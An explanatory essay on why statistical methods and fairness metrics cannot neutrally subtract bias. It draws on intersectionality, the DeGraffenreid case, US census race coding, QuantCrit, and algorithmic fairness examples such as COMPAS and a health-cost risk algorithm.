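# Why statistical methods cannot neutrally subtract bias: intersectionality and the critique of quantification and fairness metrics

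## What it means to subtract bias, and what intersectionality is

Statistical bias correction refers to methods for removing systematic error from data, estimates or automated decisions. Survey researchers reweight samples that underrepresent some groups, economists compare the pay of men and women in similar jobs, and computer scientists adjust prediction systems so that error rates match across racial groups. Scholars of race, gender and measurement dispute the frequent description of the results as neutral. They argue that the categories, recorded outcomes and standards of comparison already reflect unequal social relations, so whoever makes the correction has to decide, openly or not, what a fair world would look like. Much of this criticism draws on intersectionality, the analysis of how systems such as racism and sexism jointly shape people's lives in ways that studying each alone misses.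 Some of it is called QuantCrit, which applies critical race theory to how statistics are produced and used.

### The subtraction picture

The disputed idea is that an observed value equals a target plus a bias. The target is the value someone wants to recover, such as the true offence rate in a town. On this view, subtracting an estimate of the bias from the observed value leaves the target.

Subtracting bias works well for some instruments. If a bathroom scale shows 72 kilograms for a certified 70-kilogram weight, its owner can conclude that it reads two kilograms high and subtract two kilograms from later readings. This correction works because four conditions hold.

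1. The categories stay fixed. The owner knows which readings share the error (those from this scale), and that grouping does not shift with the thing under study.
2. The target has a definition of its own, apart from the distortion. The certified weight has a mass of 70 kilograms whatever the scale shows.
3. Some information reveals the size of the bias. Here it comes from the certified weight, which the owner did not get from the scale.
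4. The remainder still means something. A reading minus two kilograms is still somebody's weight.

This four-part division is an organising device and does not come from any single author. It is useful because the objections to statistical correction concern different conditions, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

A correction is neutral here if someone could justify it without any contested judgment about what is fair or what the world should look like. Correcting an inaccurate scale is neutral in this sense because, although the kilogram is a convention, nobody disputes it on grounds of justice. Some corrections are therefore neutral, and the open question is whether corrections to data about people in unequal positions can be.

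Few researchers would defend the one-line equation as a full account of their work, but something like it guides much of their practice. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) notes that artificial intelligence researchers tend to treat a "fair" algorithm and a "de-biased" one as the same thing, and argues that fairness takes more. They usually check their results with fairness metrics, numbers that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. According to Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, algorithmic systems frequently encode historical biases, yet people often perceive them as neutral and objective.

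### An unbiased estimate of an unjust situation

"Bias" has two meanings, and the subtraction picture runs them together. In everyday speech a biased employer treats people unjustly. In statistics, bias is the systematic difference between what a procedure estimates and a stated target value. If θ is the target and θ̂ the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the procedure. Nothing in the formula refers to justice.

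In a hypothetical car plant, a company rule keeps women off the assembly line, which pays $30 an hour. All the women work in upholstery for $20 an hour, and all the men work on the line. A researcher draws random samples from the payroll and compares men's and women's average pay. Each sample gives a gap of $10, the same as the full payroll. The estimate has no statistical bias to subtract, even though the rule that produced the gap is unjust.

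If the researcher instead wants the gap that would exist without the rule, the same $10 may be badly biased. The size of the bias depends on where the women would work if they could choose.

| Target | Value of the target | Bias in the $10 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The gap on the payroll | $10 | $0 |
| The gap without the rule, if half the women would work on the line | $5 | $5 |
| The gap without the rule, if all the women would work on the line | $0 | $10 |

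All the rows rest on the same payroll. A bigger sample from a more varied plant would measure the observed gap more precisely, but it would not help anyone choose a row, because the two parts add up to $10 in each (10 + 0, 5 + 5, 0 + 10). To choose, the researcher has to know how many women would take line jobs. That is a question about cause and effect, and evidence from other plants might help answer it. But neither the payroll nor even excellent causal evidence can settle whether the part of the gap that comes from women turning down line jobs counts as bias. Suppose half the women would turn the line down because its late shifts clash with childcare that falls to them and not to their husbands. Someone who regards this as free choice will put the remaining $5 in the target, while someone who regards it as more of the same inequality will put it in the bias.

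Statisticians can fairly reply that their definition of bias never implied it could be subtracted neutrally, since it makes bias relative to a target that somebody must state. This narrows the dispute to cases where an analyst leaves the target unstated or presents it as the only possible choice.

Injustice can also produce statistical bias in the strict sense. In *Mapping the Margins*, a study of violence against women of colour, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1991) quotes a researcher's warning that a survey of battered women's shelters probably missed many white women, because they more often had the means to avoid a shelter. Using such a sample to describe battered women in general would misrepresent their racial make-up. A correction makes sense here if an outside source shows how many women stayed away.

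### Where intersectionality comes from

Subtracting bias presupposes that it can be separated from everything else. Black feminists in the United States had questioned whether racism and sexism could be separated well before anyone used the word "intersectionality". The Combahee River Collective, which had been meeting in Boston since 1974, described racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression as "interlocking" in *A Black Feminist Statement* (1977). Its members wrote that they found it difficult to separate race from class from sex because they mostly experienced them at the same time. Their example was the rape of Black women by white men as a weapon of political repression, which they called "neither solely racial nor solely sexual".

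On that account, it makes little sense to ask what share of the violence was racism and what share was sexism. Similarly, if a harm occurs only where two conditions meet, removing either one removes all of it, so each condition's "share" is 100% and the two add up to 200%.

Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. Mirsch and colleagues warn against crediting Crenshaw alone, because doing so hides the activists who came first. They also point to similar thinking that arose in Britain and continental Europe, often independently. In 1991, Crenshaw wrote that the earlier article aimed to show that many of Black women's experiences at work fall outside the usual boundaries of race discrimination and gender discrimination. Crenshaw also denied offering a "totalizing theory of identity", and added that class or sexuality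 often matters just as much.

Crenshaw's 1991 article distinguishes structural, political and representational intersectionality. Structural intersectionality concerns how several systems of domination together affect people's lives, which Crenshaw saw in women's shelters in minority neighbourhoods of Los Angeles. Many of the women there were poor and unemployed, with children to look after. Discrimination by employers and landlords made it harder for them to leave a violent man, and high unemployment among people of colour meant that friends and relatives were less able to take them in. A programme designed for women without these obstacles would help them only a little. Political intersectionality concerns how feminist and antiracist campaigns, each with its own agenda, both neglect violence against women of colour. Representational intersectionality concerns how popular culture portrays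 these women.

The same article describes a political view that resembles the subtraction picture. Crenshaw writes that mainstream liberal thought mostly treats race and gender as "vestiges of bias or domination" and concludes that the goal should be to empty these categories of social significance. Some feminist and antiracist movements hold instead that a shared identity can be a source of strength. This disagreement matters for the second and fourth conditions. An analyst whose target is a world in which race means nothing has sided with the liberal view, and the result of the subtraction describes people whose lives would differ from actual lives in far more than wages.

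Later writers put power at the centre. For the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, the purpose of intersectionality lies in its "attentiveness to power relations and social inequalities" (quoted in Kong). Collins and Sirma Bilge named six core themes: social justice, social inequality, relationality, social power, social context and complexity. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) explains each of them. Relationality means studying how categories and forms of power shape one another, rather than listing them side by side. Social context matters because a category's importance can vary from place to place. Mirsch and colleagues cite a scholar, Abdellatif, for whom gender was most salient in religious settings in Egypt, while race and insecure circumstances became prominent in the United Kingdom.

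Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013) argue in *Toward a Field of Intersectionality Studies* that an analysis is intersectional because of how it approaches sameness and difference in relation to power, not because it uses the word. Such an analysis treats categories as "fluid and changing" and always bound up with other categories. Kong concludes that Black women suffer oppression because racism and sexism have shaped what their identities mean and how people live them, not because they hold two identities at once. This strongly challenges the first condition, because a spreadsheet with columns for race, gender and their combination records people's positions but not what put them there.

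Intersectional research can still involve counting. Cho and colleagues treat research on how race and gender interact with class in the labour market as part of their field, and they want neither a grand theory nor a standardised method.

### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

Crenshaw's 1989 article drew on court cases that Black women had lost. In the best known, Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant. The parties largely agreed on the facts, which appear in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

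Until 1 May 1970 GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. Some women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but the only Black woman at the plant was a janitor. GM then hired six Black women for production work in 1970, eleven in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it employed 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers, a little under 2%.

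During the recession that followed, the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974. Under a "last hired-first fired" rule in the union contract, it laid off workers hired after 24 May 1968. About a quarter of all employees lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor. The rule didn't mention race or sex, but it depended on hiring dates, which the company's earlier exclusions had determined. DeGraffenreid first applied in 1968, but GM didn't hire her until June 1973 and laid her off seven months later.

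The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination in employment, and under an older civil rights statute. They asked to represent Black women as a class. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the federal district judge, Wangelin (1976), had at first found that open questions of fact and law prevented a ruling without trial. In May 1976 he changed his mind and rejected the claim in three steps.

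He first ruled that the women could sue for race discrimination, for sex discrimination, or for either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". Combining the two, he said, would create a "super-remedy" that the lawmakers had not intended.

Next he rejected the sex claim on its merits. GM had hired women before Title VII took effect, so in his view the seniority system did not perpetuate past discrimination. He also held that GM was protected because it had relied on Missouri laws restricting women's working hours. But the women in the cushion room were not Black, and their jobs counted as evidence against a complaint by Black women.

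Wangelin considered the race claim viable but did not decide it. He thought it belonged with *Mosley*, a similar suit against GM that was pending before another judge. When that judge refused to join the cases, Wangelin dismissed the whole action.

The court completed only the check by sex, although popular retellings tend to describe separate checks by race and by sex, with GM passing both. The reasoning still has a gap. "This plant hires women" and "this plant hires Black workers" can both be true while the plant hires almost no Black women, since hiring white women makes the first statement true and hiring Black men makes the second true. This is the weakness of single-axis analysis, which looks at one attribute at a time.

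A separate count of Black women would have exposed the pattern, but it would not have decided the case, because Wangelin's ruling on sex also rested on treating obedience to a state law that held women back as an innocent baseline. The choice of comparison group raises a similar problem. The appeal opinion mentions statistics that put Black women at nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis. Compared with that figure, 2% looks like near-total exclusion. A company lawyer would prefer to compare the plant with its applicants, but applicants are a poor comparison group when a hiring policy has discouraged people from applying. Four of the five plaintiffs had not applied before May 1970, and all five maintained that they would have applied in the mid-1960s if not for GM's discrimination.

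The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did not fully endorse the district court's rule against combined claims, writing that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, in light of two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent part of the case back.

*DeGraffenreid* was one of several such cases. In others, courts refused to let Black women represent all women or all Black workers. Cho and colleagues point out that the rulings were paradoxical, because they treated Black women as having too much in common with Black men and with white women to sue as a separate group, yet as too different from both to represent all Black people or all women. Courts had taken Black men as the standard case of race discrimination and white women as the standard case of sex discrimination. An analyst who estimates a "race effect" mostly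 from men and a "sex effect" mostly from white people makes the same choice, usually without noticing.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that statistics cannot neutrally subtract bias has three versions of different strength. Each needs to be tested separately, because evidence for one may not support the next.

The mildest version holds that every correction of data about social inequality requires a value judgment. In the invented car plant, someone has to decide whether a choice that childcare forces on women counts as part of the target or part of the bias. To refute this version, someone would have to produce a correction that people could accept at every step even if they disagreed about fairness. A defender of measurement can also grant the point, state the judgment openly and keep measuring.

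A second version, about information, is that data alone cannot determine the size of the bias. This can be true even when everyone agrees on values. People of every political view might want to know the true offence rates in two neighbourhoods, but arrest records will not reveal them if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely by some unknown amount. Conversely, with a complete payroll the $10 gap is certain, and people disagree only about which gap matters. Mathematics and research design can test this version by showing what outside information would reveal the bias and what assumptions that information requires.

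The most sweeping version is that numbers cannot serve justice at all. It does not follow from the other two, and several of the sharpest critics do not hold it. Ovalle and colleagues explicitly say that they do not reject fairness measures for subgroups. Mirsch and colleagues think such measures have produced important insights, though they also think that sometimes the right decision is not to deploy a system. *DeGraffenreid* also counts against it, because the five women wanted to use a number as evidence. They argued on appeal that they should be able to make their initial case by showing how few Black women worked at the plant, and the district judge's ruling on categories stood in their way.

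## Where statistical categories come from and what they leave out

Counting the Black women at a car plant requires records of each worker's race and sex. Before those records can exist, someone has to draw up a list of races and decide where each worker belongs on it. The subtraction picture assumes this work is already done, since its first condition is that the categories stay fixed while the analyst corrects everything else. The United States census is a good test of that condition because it has covered race in some form since 1790 and outside reviewers have examined how its staff process the answers.

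### How a person becomes a row

The 1790 US census categories included "free white males", "all other free persons" and "slaves", as Mandapat (2025) recounts in *Counting Race*. They sorted people by legal standing as much as by ancestry.

Today the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, defines the racial and ethnic categories used in all federal statistics. In 1977 it set four races (White, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Asian or Pacific Islander) and a separate ethnicity question, Hispanic or not. In 1997 it divided Asians from Pacific Islanders and let people choose more than one race. Congress also requires the census to offer "some other race." The 2020 census still followed these rules, which counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports that many of them chose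 a separate category when the Census Bureau tested one in 2015, but the OMB never approved it for 2020. Coritz and Marks's *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* notes that the OMB updated its standards in 2024, which now include a separate category for this group.

On the US census, most people pick their own race boxes, or someone in their household does it for them. Coders then turn the answers into categories, and in 2020 the coding changed. The new form had a line under the White box where people could write in their origins. If a woman ticked White and wrote "Mexican", coders recorded her as White and Some Other Race, so she counted as a person of two or more races. In 2010, she would have counted as White alone by ticking the same box.

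| Share in the census tables | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic people counted as White alone | 53.0% | 20.3% |
| Hispanic people counted as two or more races | 6.0% | 32.7% |
| All people counted as two or more races | 2.9% | 10.2% |

The number of Hispanic people counted as White alone fell by about 14 million in a decade when the Hispanic population grew by more than 11 million. Some of this may reflect mixed families and changing identities. But the bureau's annual American Community Survey also adopted the new form and coding in 2020, and its share of people with two or more races rose from 3.4% to 11.5% in one year, too quickly for changes in families to explain the increase. The National Academies conclude that the new procedures played a major part, but could not determine how large a part because the bureau had not coded the same answers under both sets of rules.

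Coders sometimes override people's answers. In 2020, someone who answered "not Hispanic" but wrote "Mexican" under race was recoded as Hispanic. Federal rules class Brazilians as non-Hispanic, so coders change the answers of those who say they are Hispanic. A processing error left this recoding out of the 2020 annual survey, and 70% of Brazilians were counted as Hispanic, against 3 or 4% in 2019 and 2021. Most Brazilians in the survey evidently called themselves Hispanic, and the bureau normally recodes them as non-Hispanic.

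When an answer about race is missing, the Census Bureau fills it in. It did this for 9.2% of people in 2020, up from 4.1% in 2010. Staff first look for another answer from the same person or household, and as a last resort they copy the race of a neighbour. Among households that census takers had to interview, about 14% of the race entries came from neighbours. Guessing from a neighbour's race works best where neighbours are of the same race, so its accuracy depends on residential segregation.

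The census also misses people altogether. In 2020 it undercounted Black people, Hispanic people and Native Americans on reservations, while it overcounted white and Asian people. The gap in coverage between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people widened from 2.4 percentage points in 2010 to 6.6 in 2020. The Census Bureau knows this because it runs a separate survey after each census and compares the two. Using the survey to correct the count comes close to neutrally subtracting bias, because the number of residents is defined independently of the count and the survey shows the size of the error. People who disagree about fairness could accept this correction, as long as they accept the bureau's definition of who is Hispanic.

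Leaving race out does not avoid these decisions. In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) still planned a combined question on race and ethnicity for 2030. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed dropping the question from the census form, arguing that a "colorblind" count should not be distorted by questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the proposal had drawn more than 100,000 public comments by the start of November. The bureau could still take people's race from government records, but civil rights advocates object that officials would then decide it instead of the people themselves. In *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, Grossi (2026) summarises the commentator Paul Starr's warning that the change could damage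 the population figures used to calculate birth, death and disease rates for each race. A health department cannot calculate a death rate for Black residents without knowing how many Black residents there are.

### Eugenics and the origins of statistics

Some critics think the problem extends beyond the categories to the statistical methods themselves. Francis Galton developed correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together, in the 1880s. Around the same time, he founded modern eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. Karl Pearson, whom the usual correlation coefficient is named after, held the Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, Pearson's successor in that chair, developed the analysis of variance, a standard way to compare group averages.

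Their politics shaped their published science. *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (Clayton, 2024) describes a 1904 paper in which Pearson analysed teachers' ratings of the mental characteristics of thousands of pairs of siblings. Siblings' ratings correlated about as strongly as their height or eye colour did. Pearson concluded that people inherit mental traits in the same way as physical ones, warned that Britain's "mentally better stock" was having too few children, and proposed changing the relative fertility of "the good and the bad stocks".

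In *Redirect that data*, the sociologist Tukufu Zuberi (2001) argues that this history still matters because academics continue to use race as a cause of social differences. In *White Logic, White Methods* (2008), Zuberi and Eduardo Bonilla-Silva developed their argument that social statistics kept treating race as a fixed trait of individuals, when it is a position that societies assign to people. Castillo and Strunk (2025) go further in *How to QuantCrit*, calling the history of statistical methods in education and psychology "inherently racist" and writing that racism is "baked into the bread".

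The obvious objection is that a method's origin does not settle whether it works. The correlation between the heights of parents and children is the same whoever calculates it. Pearson's conclusion also fails by ordinary statistical standards, whatever his politics, because siblings share a home as well as ancestors. Clayton grants that correlation can validly predict a missing value from similar data, such as a soldier's hat size from his height, but maintains that its founders designed it to pass for causation. Clayton's own history makes this look too simple. Galton first explained the tendency of very tall parents to have less tall children by the influence of distant ancestors. He had wanted to believe this, but the mathematics counted against it, and he gave up the theory after noticing that very tall children also tend to have less tall parents.

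So "baked into the bread" is too strong a claim about formulas, but part of the historical argument holds. A correlation doesn't show what caused it, so whoever interprets it has to supply a cause, as the eugenicists did with heredity. A modern analyst can easily make a similar mistake when a table has a column for race but none for how landlords or teachers treated people.

The objection also works better for formulas than for categories. The formula for correlation would be the same if Galton had studied only sweet peas. But a category like "White" in the census is defined entirely by the rules for who belongs in it, so examining where it came from is also examining its meaning. When those rules changed in 2020, millions of people were reclassified.

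Zuberi writes that phasing out racial data would be better scientifically, but that in a racially divided world it would only allow people to ignore discrimination. He does not conclude that governments should stop collecting the data.

### QuantCrit's five principles

Critical race theory began among American legal scholars, who treat race as a social creation and racism as a normal part of how society works. In *QuantCrit*, Gillborn, Warmington and Demack (2017) applied it to education statistics and proposed five principles.

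1. Racism is central. It is complex and changes over time, so it does not translate easily into numbers, and analysts who ignore it tend to make existing inequalities look legitimate.
2. Numbers are not neutral. People often gather and analyse data in ways that reflect the assumptions of white elites. One example is the official value-added scores for English schools, which built in an expectation of lower attainment by Black Caribbean pupils.
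3. Categories are neither natural nor given. Where race goes along with a worse outcome, the likely cause is racism, and the authors suggest writing "race/racism" in place of "race" as a reminder.
4. Data cannot speak for itself. Researchers should draw on the knowledge of people who have experienced racism when they interpret results.
5. Statistics should serve social justice. They have no inherent value, but they can help to expose unfair treatment.

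A 2010 British government paper shows what the third principle is meant to prevent. It reported that schools excluded Black boys three times as often as the average pupil and called this a serious inequality. To remedy it, the paper proposed giving teachers more power to deal with disruptive behaviour. In Gillborn and colleagues' reading, ministers had assumed that the problem lay with the boys and not with school discipline.

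Gillborn and colleagues recommend "principled ambivalence" toward numbers, which means using statistics without granting them more authority than interviews or observation. They think numbers are good at showing the large structures in which people live, but worse at showing how those structures work from day to day.

### Too few groups and too many

In November 2015, several British newspapers reported that white British pupils were the least likely to go to university. The figures, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, covered all types of universities. Gillborn and colleagues looked at the Russell Group, a set of elite research universities. Minority students as a group were roughly as likely to get in as white students, but white British students were almost five times more likely to enter than Black Caribbean students.

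Both findings can be true at once, as these invented numbers show.

| Group | Students | Entered an elite university | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All minority students | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| – Indian | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| – Black Caribbean | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| – Other minority groups | 400 | 24 | 6% |

The pooled rate is an average weighted by the size of each group. If the next cohort had 200 Indian and 400 Black Caribbean students and every group's chances stayed the same, the pooled rate would fall to 6.8% and a gap between white and minority students would appear.

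If, as in the real comparison, minority students as a whole match white students while Black Caribbean students fall far behind, the remaining minority students must do about as well as white students or better. Gillborn and colleagues do not pursue this implication. The data therefore support the claim that Black Caribbean students are severely disadvantaged, but not that white students have an advantage over every minority. They also make the "race/racism" rule awkward, because it suggests a single explanation for groups with very different results. Racism may hold Indian students back as well, but their entry rate alone cannot show it.

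Even after the groups are settled, the analyst has to choose how to compare them. Among graduates, 22.4% of white students and 8.7% of Black students received first-class degrees, so white students were about 2.6 times as likely to get one. Gillborn and colleagues report that white students' odds were around three times as high, which is also correct, because odds divide the share who received a first by the share who did not. The odds comparison makes the gap look larger, though both figures describe the same students.

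Dividing people into finer categories can hide differences between groups. Gillborn and colleagues worked with a school that reported no significant differences in attainment between ethnic groups. The school was using more than 70 categories, and few of them contained enough pupils for a statistical test to detect a difference.

A school of 1,000 pupils divided evenly into 70 categories would have about 14 in each. If 50% of one group passed an exam and 70% of another did, the uncertainty in that 20-point gap (its standard error) would be about 18 points, so the gap would not be statistically significant. With 300 pupils in each group, the uncertainty would fall to about 4 points and the same gap would be clearly significant. The result for the smaller groups therefore doesn't show that they perform equally, only that they are too small for the school to detect a gap of this size reliably.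 Machine learning researchers have the same problem when they test a system on many small groups.

Analysts can use statistical theory to calculate how many pupils they need to detect a gap of a given size. Whether Black Caribbean and Indian pupils belong in one group depends on which inequality the analyst is looking for, so statistical theory cannot determine it.

### Objections to QuantCrit and its recent use

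In *How to "QuantCrit"*, Castillo and Gillborn (2023) describe "ferocious criticism" from people who see numbers as simply objective facts. That position is hard to defend after the 2020 census. A sceptical statistician could make the better objection that an analyst who assumes from the start that racism is central, and who wants the results to serve a cause, may never find a result that counts against the assumption.

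QuantCrit's defenders answer that every analysis starts from assumptions and that researchers should state theirs. Castillo and Gillborn recommend a positionality statement, in which researchers describe their background and possible blind spots, though they concede that it does not guarantee good work. The defenders are right that an analysis still has assumptions when researchers don't state them, but disclosing assumptions does not test them. The university example is more persuasive, because the gap between white and Black Caribbean students could have turned out to be small.

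Sablan, a friendlier critic, worried in 2019 that QuantCrit gave researchers too little guidance on method. Castillo and Gillborn respond with practical questions, including which denominator to use. They discuss a 2017 study by Fryer, which found that American police shoot the same proportion of the Black, white and Latino people they stop. If police stopped Black residents three times as often as white residents and shot the same share of those they stopped, Black residents would face three times the risk of being shot. The rate per stop measures what officers do after a stop begins, while the rate per resident also reflects whom they choose to stop.

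Much of this is good statistical practice, whatever it is called, and Castillo and Gillborn acknowledge that many quantitative researchers already work critically. Their advice on wording is more distinctive. Instead of asking why Black boys are expelled at higher rates, they would ask "Why do schools expel disproportionate numbers of Black boys?" This draws attention to school policy, but it also suggests in advance that the school is the cause, much as the first wording suggests that the boys are. A researcher could ask what accounts for the difference in expulsion rates, but would still have to decide whether to collect data on pupils' behaviour, teachers' decisions or both.

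QuantCrit has spread quickly. Castillo and Gillborn found four published sources that mentioned it before 2017 and more than 160 between then and early 2021. Recent work has concentrated on training and guidance. Frisby (2024), in *Critical Quantitative Literacy*, offers a way to teach statistics that draws on critical theories without requiring any particular one. Castillo and Strunk's 2025 book turns each QuantCrit principle into steps for education researchers. Young, Young and Edosomwan (2025), in *The Intersection of Race, Data, and Learning*, urge mathematics education researchers to adopt the approach, and a workshop at SSWR (2026), a social work research conference, taught it in January. This work provides the guidance Sablan requested, but it does less to address the doubts of a sceptical statistician, who would want to see cases where a QuantCrit analysis and a conventional one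 disagree about the same data and later evidence favours QuantCrit.

### Race labels in algorithmic fairness research

Researchers who study the fairness of automated decisions inherit all these problems, because most of their methods need data on each person's group. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that the field treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals, when it is better understood as a relation between people and institutions.

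Their main example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the software's results for Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the dispute that followed became the best known in the field. The race labels came from the county sheriff's office. They resembled the census categories, except that they listed Hispanic as a race and had no category for Pacific Islanders. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Elsewhere, police may record race from what a person says, from state files or from what an officer sees, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver has noted that one person's recorded race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction. If clerks listed some Black Hispanic defendants as Hispanic, the Black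 group did not include them, which may have changed its error rate.

Some researchers have tried to avoid racial labels. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis software, they sorted faces by skin tone because labels for race and ethnicity are unstable. Benthall and Haynes proposed having software find "race-like" groups in data on residential segregation, without using official categories. They wanted to keep machines from entrenching racial categories, and also from reproducing racial inequality by ignoring race.

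Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but doubt that replacing race with groups derived from segregated housing would solve it. Race has real effects on people's lives, so a substitute may miss what needs measuring. Groups based on housing may also make little sense in a study of courts or hiring. And people will still interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite warnings from genomics researchers.

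They recommend treating race as having several dimensions. The race that an officer perceives matters most in a study of police stops, while the race a person identifies with may matter more in a study of political views. Someone whom strangers take to be white but who identifies as Black would then be classified as white in the first study and Black in the second. This conflicts with the subtraction picture, which requires fixed categories.

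Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to explain how they turned race into a variable, to study the processes that produce racial inequality, and to consider the views of the people these systems affect most. They still think measuring race is important, because without it nobody could tell whether a system works worse for some groups than for others.

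## When the recorded outcome is itself a product of inequality

An analyst comparing how a system treats people of different races needs data on both race and outcomes. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, called the label, often differs from what the model's users care about. A judge wants to know who will commit another crime, but the court's files show only whom the police arrested. A hospital looking for its sickest patients has records of what their care cost, and an employer looking for capable staff has managers' ratings. Each label depends partly on how an officer, doctor or manager treated someone, so unequal treatment can change the label even if offending, health or performance stays the same.

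### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that arrest records list 20% of group A and 10% of group B as offenders. If the police never arrest innocent people, then for each group

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate,

where the detection rate is the share of offenders whom the police catch. At least two very different worlds fit these records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | 20% | 10% |
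| Equal-offending world (true rate × detection rate) | 40% × 50% | 40% × 25% |
| Equal-policing world (true rate × detection rate) | 40% × 50% | 20% × 50% |

In the equal-offending world, the whole gap exists because police catch offenders in group A twice as often as those in group B. An analyst should divide A's recorded rate by 0.5 and B's by 0.25, which gives 40% for both. In the equal-policing world, group A offends twice as often, and the analyst should divide both rates by 0.5. Using the equal-offending correction there would raise group B's estimated rate from its true 20% to 40%.

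More arrest data would not help the analyst choose, because the two recorded rates depend on four unknowns. The only limit is that the police cannot catch more than 100% of offenders, so at least 20% of group A and 10% of group B must have offended. Group A's true rate could be ten times group B's (100% against 10%) or a fifth of it (20% against 100%). Testing a prediction model on new arrests would not help either, since it could predict them equally well in either case. Allowing for wrongful arrests would add two more unknowns.

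Even analysts who agreed about fairness could not tell from the records alone how large the bias is. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. An anonymous survey about offending might help, but it has its own detection rate, which is the share of offenders who admit to an offence. The analyst would need some reason to think that both groups answered equally honestly.

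### Checking a label against what it stands for

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists should use the same methods. They call what is being measured a construct and want researchers to distinguish it from whatever they use to measure it.

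Some measurement errors are harmless. If someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, the errors cancel out in the average. Averaging thousands of self-reported heights from dating websites would leave an error in place, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more.

Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model based on pupils' test scores, which suggests that the model was measuring something other than teaching. But a reliable measure can still be wrong. If police always catch half of one group's offenders and a quarter of another's, their records will be stable but will understate the second group's offending more than the first's.

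They then distinguish seven aspects of validity, which concern whether a measure captures the right thing:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Arrests fail here, because they include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with other measures that researchers have already validated.
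- Discriminant validity: the results do not track some other construct more closely than they should.
- Predictive validity: the results predict related facts that nobody used to construct the measure.
- Hypothesis validity: the results support substantial hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measure are acceptable.

Several of these checks need reliable information from outside the original records. Scores from COMPAS, the reoffending software, would probably agree with scores from another tool trained on arrests, but the two could share an error. Consequential validity, which Jacobs and Wallach explain with the question "What world do we wish to live in?", also requires a value judgment.

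*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that evaluate the output of other models. These evaluations can have systematic errors, just as a manager's ratings can.

### Health costs and health needs

In one well-documented case, researchers did have outside evidence. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, studied software that helps American health systems choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year.

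Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the software's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software didn't use race. It was trained to predict medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as transport, distrust and doctors' attitudes. The scores therefore had little statistical bias as predictions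 of cost, but a large bias as measures of health.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working system would have to predict, so the researchers trained three new models on different labels to see what such a system might achieve.

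| Label the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but made the algorithm moderately worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors' discretion made little difference to the Black share of enrolled patients, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

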